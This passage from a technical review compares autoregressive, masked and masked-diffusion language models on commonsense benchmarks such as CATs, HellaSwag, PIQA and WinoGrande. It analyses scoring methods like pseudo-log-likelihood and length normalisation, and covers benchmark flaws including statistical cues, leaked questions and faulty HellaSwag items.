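For GPT and GPT-2, the context of a word $w_k$ is all the words before it. For BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, it is all the other words in the sentence. Dividing by $n$ keeps long sentences from scoring lower just because they have more words.

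The same knowledge affects the two kinds of score differently. Suppose the candidates are one sentence about putting an elephant into a fridge and another about putting a turkey there. In a left-to-right model, the mismatch between elephants and fridges lowers the score once, at the word "fridge". In a bidirectional model, it lowers the score twice, because each word makes the other unlikely. The bidirectional score, called pseudo-log-likelihood, also has other defects.

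### The results

The table gives the share of items each model got right. A difference of 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Model | Average | Sense Making | Sense Making with Reasoning | Winograd | Conjunction | ARCT1 | ARCT2 | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.416 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| GPT | 0.537 | 0.735 | 0.318 | 0.555 | 0.831 | 0.471 | 0.524 | 0.603 | 0.261 |
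| GPT-2 base | 0.520 | 0.706 | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.787 | 0.466 | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.385 | 0.569 | 0.885 | 0.462 | 0.527 | 0.597 | 0.338 |
| BERT base | 0.569 | 0.697 | 0.418 | 0.576 | 0.891 | 0.468 | 0.503 | 0.631 | 0.364 |
| BERT large | 0.595 | 0.694 | 0.444 | 0.618 | 0.934 | 0.477 | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.395 |
| XLNet base | 0.545 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.544 | 0.809 | 0.516 | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.381 |
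| XLNet large | 0.596 | 0.583 | 0.394 | 0.636 | 0.891 | 0.563 | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.435 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.423 | 0.625 | 0.956 | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.691 | 0.414 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.670 | 0.792 | 0.512 | 0.693 | 0.962 | 0.543 | 0.599 | 0.761 | 0.500 |
| Humans | 0.945 | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.880 | 0.945 |

All nine models beat random guessing on average, but the best, RoBERTa large, scores only about halfway between guessing and human performance. It comes close to human performance on Conjunction Acceptability but stays near chance on ARCT1. The human average of 0.945 is slightly too high for a fair comparison because it counts ARCT once, whereas the models' averages count both versions. Counting both gives a human average of 0.940.

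Some statements in the paper do not match this table. Zhou and colleagues write that RoBERTa performs best on every task, but XLNet large beats it on ARCT1, by 0.563 to 0.543. They also write that BERT large and XLNet large outperform GPT-2 medium on everything except Sense Making, although GPT-2 medium scores 0.527 on ARCT2 and BERT large scores 0.517. Finally, they name ARCT as the only test on which models fail to beat chance, but GPT scores just below chance on Sense Making with Reasoning.

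These gaps are only one or two points, which is less than the chance variation in a small test. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right. For a score of 0.6 on the 273 Winograd items, it is 0.03, or three points. For the difference between two models, it can reach about four points, though it is usually somewhat smaller because both models answer the same items. Chance could easily explain BERT large's lead over GPT-2 medium on the Winograd items, which is 4.9 points, or about 13 sentences, but it is unlikely to explain RoBERTa large's lead of 12.4 points.

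The averages are less noisy. Even if every test were as small as the Winograd test, the standard error of an average would be only about one point.

### Does bidirectional context help?

The best evidence that bidirectional context helps is that BERT large outscores GPT-2 medium, 0.595 to 0.564. The two models are almost the same size, and BERT large was trained on less than half as much text, so the amount of data cannot explain its lead. BERT base outscores GPT by a similar margin, 0.569 to 0.537, but it was trained on about four times as much text, which may explain the difference.

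Sense Making is an exception in both pairs, which matters because it comes closest to testing knowledge alone. GPT, which had the least training text of all nine models, scores 0.735, about four points more than either BERT model, and GPT-2 medium scores slightly higher than GPT. BERT's advantage comes from tests where the model must choose a continuation, a reason or a linking word. The gap is largest on SWAG, where BERT large leads GPT-2 medium by 8.6 points. This pattern suggests that BERT was better at relating parts of a text to each other, not that it had learned more facts.

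Zhou and colleagues explain the benefit of bidirectional context using items that RoBERTa large got right and GPT-2 medium got wrong. In one, Sam pulls up a chair to the piano, but either the chair or the piano "was broken, so he had to stand instead". They argue that a left-to-right model lacks sufficient context for decisive words in the middle of a sentence, as here, while a bidirectional model has the full context for every word.

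This explanation is fairly weak. A left-to-right model cannot use "stand" to predict "chair", but it can use "the chair was broken" to predict "stand", and the sentence score includes that prediction. By the chain rule, a perfect left-to-right model would assign the whole sentence the correct probability. The inference might still be harder for a real model in one direction, but these examples are not enough to establish that, because RoBERTa was also trained on four times as much text as GPT-2.

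### Does more data help?

Several pairs of models allow a rough test of the claim about data. The last column gives the change in the CATs average, in points.

| Comparison | Change of objective | Training text | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT to GPT-2 base | none | at least 10 times as much | −1.7 |
| BERT base to RoBERTa base | none | about 10 times as much | +4.3 |
| BERT large to RoBERTa large | none | about 10 times as much | +7.5 |
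| BERT base to XLNet base | masked to permutation | the same, or probably about 10 times as much | −2.4 |
| BERT large to XLNet large | masked to permutation | about 10 times as much | +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium to BERT large | autoregressive to masked | less than half as much | +3.1 |

Only the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa shows a clear gain with more text. GPT-2 base does worse than GPT, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the model being too small for its training text. The kind of text may also matter. GPT was trained on books and GPT-2 on web pages, and the largest drop, 8.1 points, is on SWAG, where the model has to continue a short narrative.

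XLNet is the hardest model to reconcile with the claims that bidirectional context and more training text improve commonsense scores. The base version of BERT scored 0.569 and the base version of XLNet scored 0.545, although both use bidirectional context. If the two were trained on the same text, the masked objective did better than the permutation objective. But XLNet's developers say the public version was trained on far more text, in which case it scored lower despite that advantage.

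The large versions tie overall but differ widely on individual tests. XLNet large leads BERT large by 8.6 points on ARCT1 but trails it by 11.1 on Sense Making, where it has the lowest score of all nine models. That puts it below even XLNet base, which is about a third of its size. A poor fit between XLNet and the scoring method is a more plausible explanation than a lack of knowledge.

Results after fine-tuning partly support this reading. Liu (2020), in *QiaoNing at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, fine-tuned released models for a competition based on the two Sense Making tasks. When asked to choose the best reason why a statement is absurd, XLNet large was right 90.3% of the time, RoBERTa large 87.0% and BERT large 85.7%. XLNet large had scored lowest of the three on the same kind of question in CATs.

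But at base size, BERT stayed ahead of XLNet after fine-tuning. On the task of choosing the sensible statement, BERT scored 83.1%, XLNet 81.6%, and RoBERTa base 87.4%. Liu suggests that XLNet did worse because its pretraining did not include next-sentence prediction or a similar task. RoBERTa was also pretrained without such a task and still beat BERT, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

RoBERTa and BERT have the same objective, yet RoBERTa's gain over BERT is the largest in the table. RoBERTa base scores higher than BERT large, 0.612 against 0.595, with little more than a third of the parameters. The extra training data is only one possible explanation, because RoBERTa's developers also trained it for longer and changed other parts of the procedure.

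### A training corpus chosen to resemble the test

Another complication is that RoBERTa's high Winograd score could reflect practice on similar text rather than broader everyday knowledge. Stories, the collection selected for its similarity to the Winograd schemas, makes up about a fifth of the text Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on and is about twice as large as BERT's entire training text. Conjunction Acceptability has the same problem, because its sentences come from the Winograd set.

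The gains are some evidence that Stories did not mainly teach RoBERTa to handle Winograd sentences. If it had, RoBERTa's lead over BERT should be unusually large on that test. RoBERTa large gains 7.5 points there, the same as its average over all eight columns. It gains more on HellaSwag (10.5) and Sense Making (9.8), neither of which the filter was designed for.

This does not rule out a broader effect. Everyday stories describe what people do and what happens next, which would also help with SWAG and HellaSwag. Part of RoBERTa's lead would then come from the kind of text it was trained on rather than the amount. GPT, BERT and GPT-2 had no comparable collection, so CATs cannot separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount.

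### More steps of inference

Zhou and colleagues also looked at how accuracy changes with the difficulty of the reasoning. Two annotators counted the logical operations needed for each of 100 randomly chosen sentences from each test, and they agreed on 93% of items. One item that counts as three steps describes somebody who thinks comments add a lot to an article and looks forward to reading them, but finds that they distract from work and therefore judges comment sections a failure.

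Zhou and colleagues converted tests with more than two options to a two-choice scale and found that accuracy tended to fall as the average number of reasoning steps rose. SWAG and HellaSwag did not fit the trend, possibly because the models are better at judging what happens next than at other kinds of reasoning.

A trend across so few tests is weak evidence, because the tests also differ in topic, style and sentence length. The two Sense Making tests give a closer comparison, since both concern the same kind of absurd statement. RoBERTa large covers 58% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score when picking the sensible statement, but only 27% when picking the reason why a statement is absurd. The human figures are 98% and 96%. The reasons are longer than the statements and there are three to choose from, which may account for some of the model's drop, but these differences barely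 affect human scores.

### Dual items and consistency below chance

A model can pick the right sentence without having the relevant knowledge, for example because its words are more common. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues wrote "dual" versions of items from the Winograd, Sense Making and ARCT tests. A dual changes an item slightly but tests the same or closely related knowledge, and the change can reverse the correct answer. For example, the original item might pair "People usually like wealth" with "People hardly like wealth", and the first is right. Replacing "like" with "hate" in both sentences makes the second one right.

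There are 75 duals for each of four kinds of change. A model counts as consistent on a pair if it gets the original and the dual both right or both wrong. The table gives the share of consistent pairs for the larger models.

| Model | Added words | Deleted words | Swapped words | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
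| BERT large | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| XLNet large | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Most of these figures are well below the 0.50 expected from tossing a coin, because the correct answer changes while the model's choice often stays the same. A model that always picks the sentence with "usually" is right about "like" and wrong about "hate", so it is never consistent. If every change reverses the correct answer, consistency equals the share of pairs in which the model changes its choice. RoBERTa large's 0.29 for added words would then mean that it made the same choice in 71% of pairs.

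Low consistency also limits accuracy, because each inconsistent pair contains exactly one right answer. Even if RoBERTa large got both items right in every consistent pair, its accuracy on the originals and duals with added words would be at most $0.29 + 0.71/2 = 0.645$.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models' commonsense may remain at a "surface level", but the sentence scores allow a milder reading. Suppose "usually" has a log-probability 2 higher than "hardly" simply because it is more common, and the model's limited knowledge of how people feel about money adds 1 to that lead in the sentence with "like" and subtracts 1 in the sentence with "hate". The lead is then 3 in the first sentence and 1 in the second, so the model's answer is "usually" both times, even though its knowledge shifts the scores in the right direction. Inconsistent answers therefore show that other influences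 outweigh the knowledge, but not that the knowledge is missing.

The objectives hardly differ on this measure. Over all 300 pairs, consistency is 0.31 for GPT-2 medium, 0.33 for BERT large and 0.34 for XLNet large, each with a standard error of almost 0.03. RoBERTa large reaches 0.40, so here too the largest improvement comes with a change in training rather than in objective.

### LLaDA against Meta's LLaMA models

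After 2019, the autoregressive objective became standard for large models, and there was no masked model of similar size to compare until Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced the masked diffusion model LLaDA in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They compared it with two autoregressive models from Meta using the same test procedure. HellaSwag and PIQA were zero-shot, while each WinoGrande prompt included five solved examples. The scores are percentages.

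| Model | Objective | Training tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | masked diffusion | 2.3 trillion | 72.5 | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | autoregressive | 2 trillion | 76.0 | 79.1 | 72.5 |
| LLaMA3 8B | autoregressive | 15 trillion | 79.1 | 80.6 | 77.3 |

Nie and colleagues describe LLaDA as competitive overall with LLaMA3, based on 15 tests that include mathematics, programming and Chinese. On these three commonsense tests, LLaDA trails LLaMA3 by between 2.5 and 6.6 points, but LLaMA3 was trained on more than six times as much text. LLaMA2 is the better comparison because it was trained on about as much text as LLaDA. LLaMA2 leads LLaDA by 3.5 points on HellaSwag and 4.7 on PIQA, and trails it by 2.3 on WinoGrande.

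LLaDA and LLaMA2 still differ in the kind of text they were trained on. LLaDA scored 70.7% on school mathematics problems where LLaMA2 scored 14.3%, and 69.9% on a broad Chinese exam where LLaMA2 scored 32.5%. These gaps suggest that LLaDA's training text contained much more mathematics and Chinese, which would leave less room for English text about everyday life. Nie and colleagues likewise suspect that data quality and distribution explain both LLaDA's strengths and weaknesses. Outsiders cannot check this, because developers of large models rarely publish their training data.

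The test procedure gave LLaDA a small advantage. Its developers used guidance, a technique that favours answers that fit the question better than they fit a blank. With $r$ for the answer, $q$ for the question and $w$ for the strength of the effect, the adjusted probability is

$$\tilde{p}(r \mid q) \propto \frac{p_\theta(r \mid q)^{1+w}}{p_\theta(r \mid \text{masks})^{w}}.$$

They tried five values of $w$, including zero, and reported the best result for each of the three tests. The gain from guidance was probably modest, since guidance on a much smaller model raised HellaSwag from 33.5% to 34.1% and left PIQA almost unchanged at 60.4% (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*).

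LLaDA's developers also trained autoregressive models on LLaDA's data. In one pair, both models had 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture. A larger pair compared LLaDA 8B with an autoregressive model of 6.8 billion parameters. Across six tests, the two objectives performed about equally well overall as computation increased. The exception was PIQA, where LLaDA did worse, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Because these models shared their training data, the data alone cannot explain LLaDA's weakness on PIQA. The developers lacked the resources to train the autoregressive model on the same scale as the final LLaDA.

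### Later masked diffusion models

LLaDA's successor, iLLaDA, shows how much a model can improve with more training on the same objective. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained iLLaDA, which is about the same size as LLaDA, on 12 trillion tokens. They compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from Alibaba, and with Dream 7B, which was made by training Qwen2.5 further as a diffusion model.

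| Model | Training | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 trillion tokens, masked diffusion | 70.5 |
| iLLaDA 8B | 12 trillion tokens, masked diffusion | 76.6 |
| Dream 7B | 18 trillion tokens autoregressive, then 0.6 trillion diffusion | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 trillion tokens, autoregressive | 79.0 |

LLaDA's score here is two points lower than in the comparison with LLaMA, presumably because the test settings differ. iLLaDA averages 63.9 across eight tests, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5. It leads Qwen2.5 by 2.9 points on the exam questions in MMLU but still trails it by 2.4 points on HellaSwag. Similarly, LLaDA matches LLaMA3 on MMLU but trails it on HellaSwag and PIQA.

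Scoring may be part of the reason. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so a masked diffusion model needs only one prediction to score it. Answers in HellaSwag and PIQA are phrases or sentences, and such a model can only approximate their probability by averaging over many random ways of hiding words. Nie and colleagues therefore tried another rule, in which they hide the whole answer, reveal the true word the model gives the highest probability, and repeat until no word is hidden, adding up the log-probabilities. This raised iLLaDA's score from 74.3% to 76.6% on HellaSwag and from 77.2% to 78.5% on PIQA. With the older rule, the gap to Qwen2.5 on HellaSwag would have been about twice as large, at 4.7 points.

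The scoring method makes an even bigger difference for the model in *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), which was trained half on the autoregressive objective and half on masked diffusion. On a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect score is 100, the paper reports 29.8 on HellaSwag with pseudo-log-likelihood and 21.3 with the usual masked diffusion score.

Dream's result fits this explanation but does not prove it. The model started from Qwen2.5's weights, yet it scores 5.7 points lower on HellaSwag. Either the additional training erased some of Qwen2.5's knowledge, or the diffusion score understates what Dream knows.

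*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has since scaled masked diffusion models to 100 billion parameters. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that most recent large diffusion models are hybrids. They generate blocks of 4 to 32 tokens from left to right and use masked diffusion only within each block. Comparing a hybrid with an autoregressive model therefore provides weaker evidence about the masked objective than comparing LLaDA with one.

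Among small models trained on identical data, autoregressive models also tend to score higher on these tests. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data*, found that masked diffusion scored lower than autoregressive models on HellaSwag at every size they tried, though the gap did not widen as the models grew. With equal computation, Wang and colleagues measured 40.1% for the autoregressive model and 33.4% for masked diffusion on HellaSwag, and 67.7% and 61.0% respectively on PIQA. These models were trained with at most about a thousandth of LLaDA's computation, and their WinoGrande scores were still at chance.

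### Why the choice of pair matters

A single released model can show that an objective is not necessary for a certain level of performance. iLLaDA reached 76.6% on HellaSwag without any left-to-right pretraining, so a model does not need that objective to acquire the kind of everyday knowledge HellaSwag tests.

Measuring how much the pretraining objective contributes is hard because the result depends on which models are compared. On HellaSwag, the masked diffusion model LLaDA scores 6.6 points below LLaMA3, while iLLaDA, also a masked diffusion model, scores 0.6 points above LLaMA2. In both comparisons, the higher-scoring model was trained on about six times as much text.

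The most informative pairs are those in which the winner had no such advantage. BERT large beat GPT-2 medium on the CATs average with less than half the text. LLaMA2 beat LLaDA on HellaSwag and PIQA with slightly less text, fewer parameters and no guidance. These two results favour opposite objectives, possibly because BERT learned with 85% of the text visible and LLaDA with only half visible on average. The pairs also differ in the type of training text and the way sentences were scored, and either could be responsible instead.

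## How scoring methods and flawed tests change the comparison

BERT large beat GPT-2 medium by 3.1 points on CATs, but Zhou and colleagues calculated the two models' scores differently. GPT-2's score is a sentence's log probability divided by its length. BERT's score is a sum of masked predictions that doesn't correspond to the probability of any sentence. Part of the gap may therefore come from the scoring. The tests also have flaws, some of which affect one model more than another.

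### Log-likelihood and pseudo-log-likelihood

For a left-to-right model, the log-probabilities of the words add up to the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives the sentence. Masked models have no such shortcut. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, make one copy of the sentence per token, hide a different token in each copy, and add up the log-probabilities of the true tokens:

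$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(w_k \mid \text{all other tokens of } S).$$

The pseudo-log-likelihood of a text is the sum of each word's log-probability given all the other words. "Masked Language Model Scoring" uses the two-word text "San Francisco" as an example. GPT-2 medium, which predicts each word only from the words before it, gives "San" a log-probability of −7.75, because almost anything could start a text, and "Francisco" −0.94. The total is −8.69, or a probability of about one in 6,000. RoBERTa large predicts "San" from "Francisco" almost with certainty (−0.006) and "Francisco" from "San" at −1.00, for a total of −1.01. If this total were the text's log-probability, more than a third of all two-word texts would be "San Francisco".

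The glass and ball example shows that the problem remains even if the masked model is perfect. The last column shows the product of the model's two predictions for each text.

| Text | True probability | Product of masked predictions |
|---|---|---|
| glass shattered | 0.100 | 0.93 × 0.50 = 0.463 |
| glass bounced | 0.100 | 0.11 × 0.50 = 0.056 |
| ball shattered | 0.008 | 0.07 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| ball bounced | 0.792 | 0.89 × 0.99 = 0.879 |

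The products add up to 1.40 instead of 1. They also put "glass shattered" eight times ahead of "glass bounced", although the two texts are equally common. For a text of two words $a$ and $b$, the reason is easy to see:

$$\text{PLL}(a, b) = \log p(a, b) + \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The second term is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. The pseudo-log-likelihood therefore counts association on top of probability. This may well help on a commonsense test, since shattering is typical of glass and bouncing is not. But as a result, a masked model can score higher than a left-to-right model with the same knowledge.

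Zhou and colleagues try to derive the bidirectional score from the joint probability. They start from the chain rule, then assume that each word is independent of the words after it, so that each prediction can use the later words too. If this held for every word, no word in a sentence would carry information about any other. "Shattered" would be as likely after "ball" as after "glass", and there would be no commonsense to test. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) notes that a sentence's probability does not decompose into masked-token probabilities. Consistent masked predictions do determine the joint distribution, but adding them up does not recover it.

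### Rare words split into several tokens

In the sentence "The traveler lost the souvenir", BERT splits "souvenir" into three tokens, "so", "uven" and "ir". The pseudo-log-likelihood hides them one at a time, so the two visible pieces make the third very easy to predict. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, correct this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. Both methods leave the rest of the sentence visible.

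| Token to predict | Visible pieces, original score | Visible pieces, corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| so | uven, ir | none |
| uven | so, ir | so |
| ir | so, uven | so, uven |

Suppose that, given the rest of the sentence, BERT assigns a probability of 0.002 to "so" as the start of the missing word, 0.5 to "uven" coming next, and 1 to "ir" after that. The corrected score multiplies these to get 0.001, which by the chain rule is the probability of the whole word given the rest of the sentence. The original score might give each piece 0.98, for a product of 0.94, so the rare word would score far higher than a common one that BERT keeps whole and gives a probability of 0.05.

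Kauf and Ivanova tested both scores on 782 pairs of short sentences about plausible and implausible events, in which BERT splits about a fifth of the words into multiple tokens. Under the original score, sentences with more tokens tended to be rated more likely, the opposite of what one would expect. The correction removed this effect and brought BERT's scores much closer to GPT-2's.

On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that test grammar, the correction raised RoBERTa large from 86.5% to 87.5% and BERT large from 84.8% to 85.0%. GPT-2 medium scored 82.6% on the same set in Salazar and colleagues' experiments, so here the correction slightly widens the masked models' lead. Inflation can raise the score of the wrong answer as well as the right one, so it doesn't always help a masked model. It also affects some masked models more than others. In a large collection of ordinary English, RoBERTa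 splits 25% of words and BERT only 8%. CATs uses the original score for both.

In theory, scoring both kinds of model from left to right gives the most comparable results. Kauf and Ivanova tried this by hiding each target token and everything after it. BERT large then fell to 59.8% on BLiMP, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while RoBERTa large scored 80.4%. Most of these inputs had far more hidden text than BERT's training examples, so BERT's score mostly measures how well it handles unfamiliar input.

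### Dividing by length

Dividing a score by the number of words, as CATs does, can change which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer has four tokens with a log-probability of −2 each and another has ten tokens at −1 each. The short answer has the higher total (−8 against −10), but the long answer has the higher average (−1 against −2).

Dividing a score by length works better for masked models such as BERT than for left-to-right models such as GPT-2. Salazar and colleagues found that GPT-2's loss is highest on the first token and falls as context accumulates, whereas BERT's is about the same at every position. Averaging therefore roughly cancels the effect of length for BERT but biases GPT-2 towards long answers. This may explain part of BERT large's 8.6-point lead on SWAG, where the answers vary in length. The bias matters much less on Sense Making, where the sentences differ by one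 word and GPT-2 medium is ahead.

Leaving out the division can also change the gap. Abramson and Emami (2022), in *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring*, scored released models on the Winograd schemas without it. GPT-2 medium got almost the same score as in CATs, 57.2%, but RoBERTa large got 76.8%, up from 69.3%, so its lead grew from 12 points to almost 20. Their percentages fit a version of the test with 285 sentences instead of 273, but the extra sentences could explain little more than one point of RoBERTa's increase. Abramson and Emami also used different software, which may have contributed.

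### Different wordings of the same answer

One CommonsenseQA question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. As Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition*, a left-to-right model spreads its probability over every possible answer, including "bathtub", which is not on the list. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may win. They suggest comparing each answer's probability with what it would be without the question:

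$$\text{score}(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid \text{question}) - \log p_\theta(y \mid \text{neutral lead-in}).$$

The lead-in is a phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the lead-in alone, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0004. "Puddle" has the higher probability after the question, but the question makes "whirlpool bath" 200 times more likely and "puddle" only 10 times more likely.

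This adjusted score is again a pointwise mutual information. The pseudo-log-likelihood already contains a similar term, because "whirlpool" no longer has to share probability with "bathtub" once the model can see "bath". A left-to-right model's score includes the adjustment only if the tester adds it.

Holtzman and colleagues scored the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in several ways. The figures are percentages.

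| Scoring rule | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability of the answer | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| Average per token | 77.2 | 57.4 |
| Adjusted for wording | 53.5 | 66.7 |
| Lead-in only, without the question | 43.5 | 16.3 |

A single model's HellaSwag score varies by 24 points across the first three scoring rules, while LLaMA2 and LLaDA differ by 3.5 points on that test. The best rule on one test is also the worst on the other.

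Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between wordings can change a model's answer. If the top option has a probability of 0.55 and the next 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings, which is too little to lift the second option above the first. They found that when the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition affected no more than 5% of answers in models trained to follow instructions. But listing the options reduced accuracy in some models trained only to predict the next token.

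The test format can even reverse a ranking. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested two autoregressive models with 32 billion parameters on HellaSwag. OLMo 2 beat Qwen 2.5 by 87% to 84% when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave the endings. When the prompt listed all four endings and the model had to choose one, Qwen won by 92% to 86%.

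### Scoring only the words after the changed one

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, tested left-to-right models on Winograd schemas by replacing the pronoun with each candidate, as CATs later did. Their models were recurrent networks, an older type than transformers. The full score is the probability of the whole sentence. The partial score covers only the words after the candidate:

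$$\text{partial}(c) = p_\theta(\text{is too big} \mid \text{The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because } c).$$

The words before the candidate are the same in both sentences, so the full score depends only on the candidate and what follows it. With made-up probabilities, the calculation could look like this:

| Candidate | Probability of candidate | Probability of "is too big" after it | Product |
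|---|---|---|---|
| the trophy | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |
| the suitcase | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.00008 |

Full scoring picks the suitcase because "suitcase" is the more common word. Partial scoring picks the trophy because it leaves out the probability of the noun itself, which comes before the decisive word, "big".

Trinh and Le looked for the words behind the models' choices by comparing each word's probability after the right candidate with its probability after the wrong one. In 97 of the 133 items the models answered correctly, the decisive word was among the two with the largest ratio between these probabilities. So left-to-right models use later evidence to resolve an earlier reference.

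It is unclear how much partial scoring improves accuracy. It raised a word-level model trained on books from 53.8% to 56.4%, or seven more correct sentences, but left a character-level model at 51.3%. Trinh and Le report that partial scoring corrected 64 of the 102 mistakes one model made with full scoring, but it must also have made many correct answers wrong. Correcting 64 mistakes without adding any would have meant 86% accuracy, and none of their systems got above 63.7%. CATs uses full scoring for GPT and GPT-2, so it may understate their Winograd performance, though perhaps not by much.

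### Statistical cues and leaked questions

A statistical cue is a word that appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. If "not" is a cue in ARCT, a model can learn to choose the assumption with "not" and ignore the argument. ARCT2 adds a negated version of each item, in which the other assumption is right, so "not" appears equally often in right and wrong answers.

All nine models scored 0.7 to 6.5 points higher on ARCT2 than on ARCT1, whereas their scores should have dropped if cues had inflated the CATs results. Cues are mainly a problem for fine-tuned scores, because learning a cue takes labelled examples, which a zero-shot test doesn't provide. In zero-shot tests, uneven wording may even have lowered scores, since five of the nine models were below chance on ARCT1.

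Leaked questions are a bigger problem for zero-shot tests. Trinh and Le found questions from a related pronoun test in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and removed them before training. Abramson and Emami note that GPT-3's developers marked its 88.3% score on the Winograd schemas with an asterisk because its training text contained part of the test. A larger collection of web text is more likely to include test questions, so a leak can look like a benefit of more data.

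Training text can raise a model's test score without containing the test questions. To create Stories, a collection later used to train RoBERTa, Trinh and Le ranked Common Crawl documents by the short word sequences they shared with the test questions and kept the top 0.1%. The best match scored only 0.083, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet one model trained on Stories got 62.6% of the Winograd schemas right, while a combination of ten models trained on other text got 61.5%.

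WinoGrande provides a check on a much larger set. Abramson and Emami scored the same models on more than 40,000 of its questions.

| Model | Objective | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | autoregressive | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| BERT large, whole-word version | masked | 66.0 | 57.3 |
| RoBERTa large | masked | 76.8 | 70.8 |
| ALBERT xxlarge | masked | 81.1 | 76.7 |

BERT's lead over GPT-2 shrinks from 8.8 points to 0.9, while RoBERTa keeps a 14-point lead. On this evidence, the masked objective alone gives little advantage on Winograd-style questions. The comparison may be slightly unfair to masked models, though, because WinoGrande used RoBERTa to filter out easy questions.

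ALBERT's results also make it less clear that more training data helps. ALBERT reuses the same parameters in all its layers and had about a tenth of RoBERTa's training text, yet it beats RoBERTa on both tests and averages 0.701 on CATs, compared with 0.670. It needs over four times as much computing time to score the sentences, so a lot of computation per word may make up for less text.

### Faults in HellaSwag

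Chizhov and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set for faults. On a sample, the model agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The table gives the percentage of questions with each fault.

| Fault | All questions | From video captions | From WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors in the question | 30.9 | 46.1 | 23.6 |
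| Language errors in the right ending | 24.1 | 17.3 | 27.3 |
| Language errors in a wrong ending | 68.6 | 54.6 | 75.2 |
| Utterly implausible wrong ending | 85.1 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| More than one right ending | 8.0 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Wrong ending marked as right | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

One wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. A model can reject that without knowing anything about cars or even reading the question. CATs includes only the video questions, which have fewer absurd endings but are more often ambiguous.

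When Chizhov and colleagues deleted the question and kept only the endings, an average of 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. For 18% of items, all ten models in one comparison chose the right ending without the question. Leaked test items are unlikely to be the main reason answers stayed the same, because many of the unchanged answers were wrong. But Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy fell from 84% to about 62% without the question, so the test measures some understanding of context as well as the ability to spot bad text.

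Length is another shortcut. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest, and 59% otherwise.

HellaSwag is also a poor test for comparing GPT with BERT because its creators used both models to build it. Chizhov and colleagues report that the original GPT generated the wrong endings, and Holtzman and colleagues report that BERT filtered them. A model is likely to give a high probability to endings it generated, which probably explains why, in CATs, GPT beats GPT-2 base by 8 points on SWAG but trails it by 4 on HellaSwag, where GPT is barely above chance. The filter also works against BERT, since it kept the endings that BERT often failed to reject.

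### Which tests still separate strong models

Chizhov and colleagues ran the same check on PIQA and WinoGrande with Google's Gemma 3 12B. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Random guessing | Full question | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 |

When the question is removed, accuracy drops to chance only on WinoGrande. On PIQA, including the question raises accuracy by only nine points. LLaDA scores 4.7 points below LLaMA2 on PIQA, and part of that gap could therefore come from how the two models score short pieces of text rather than from what they know about physical objects.

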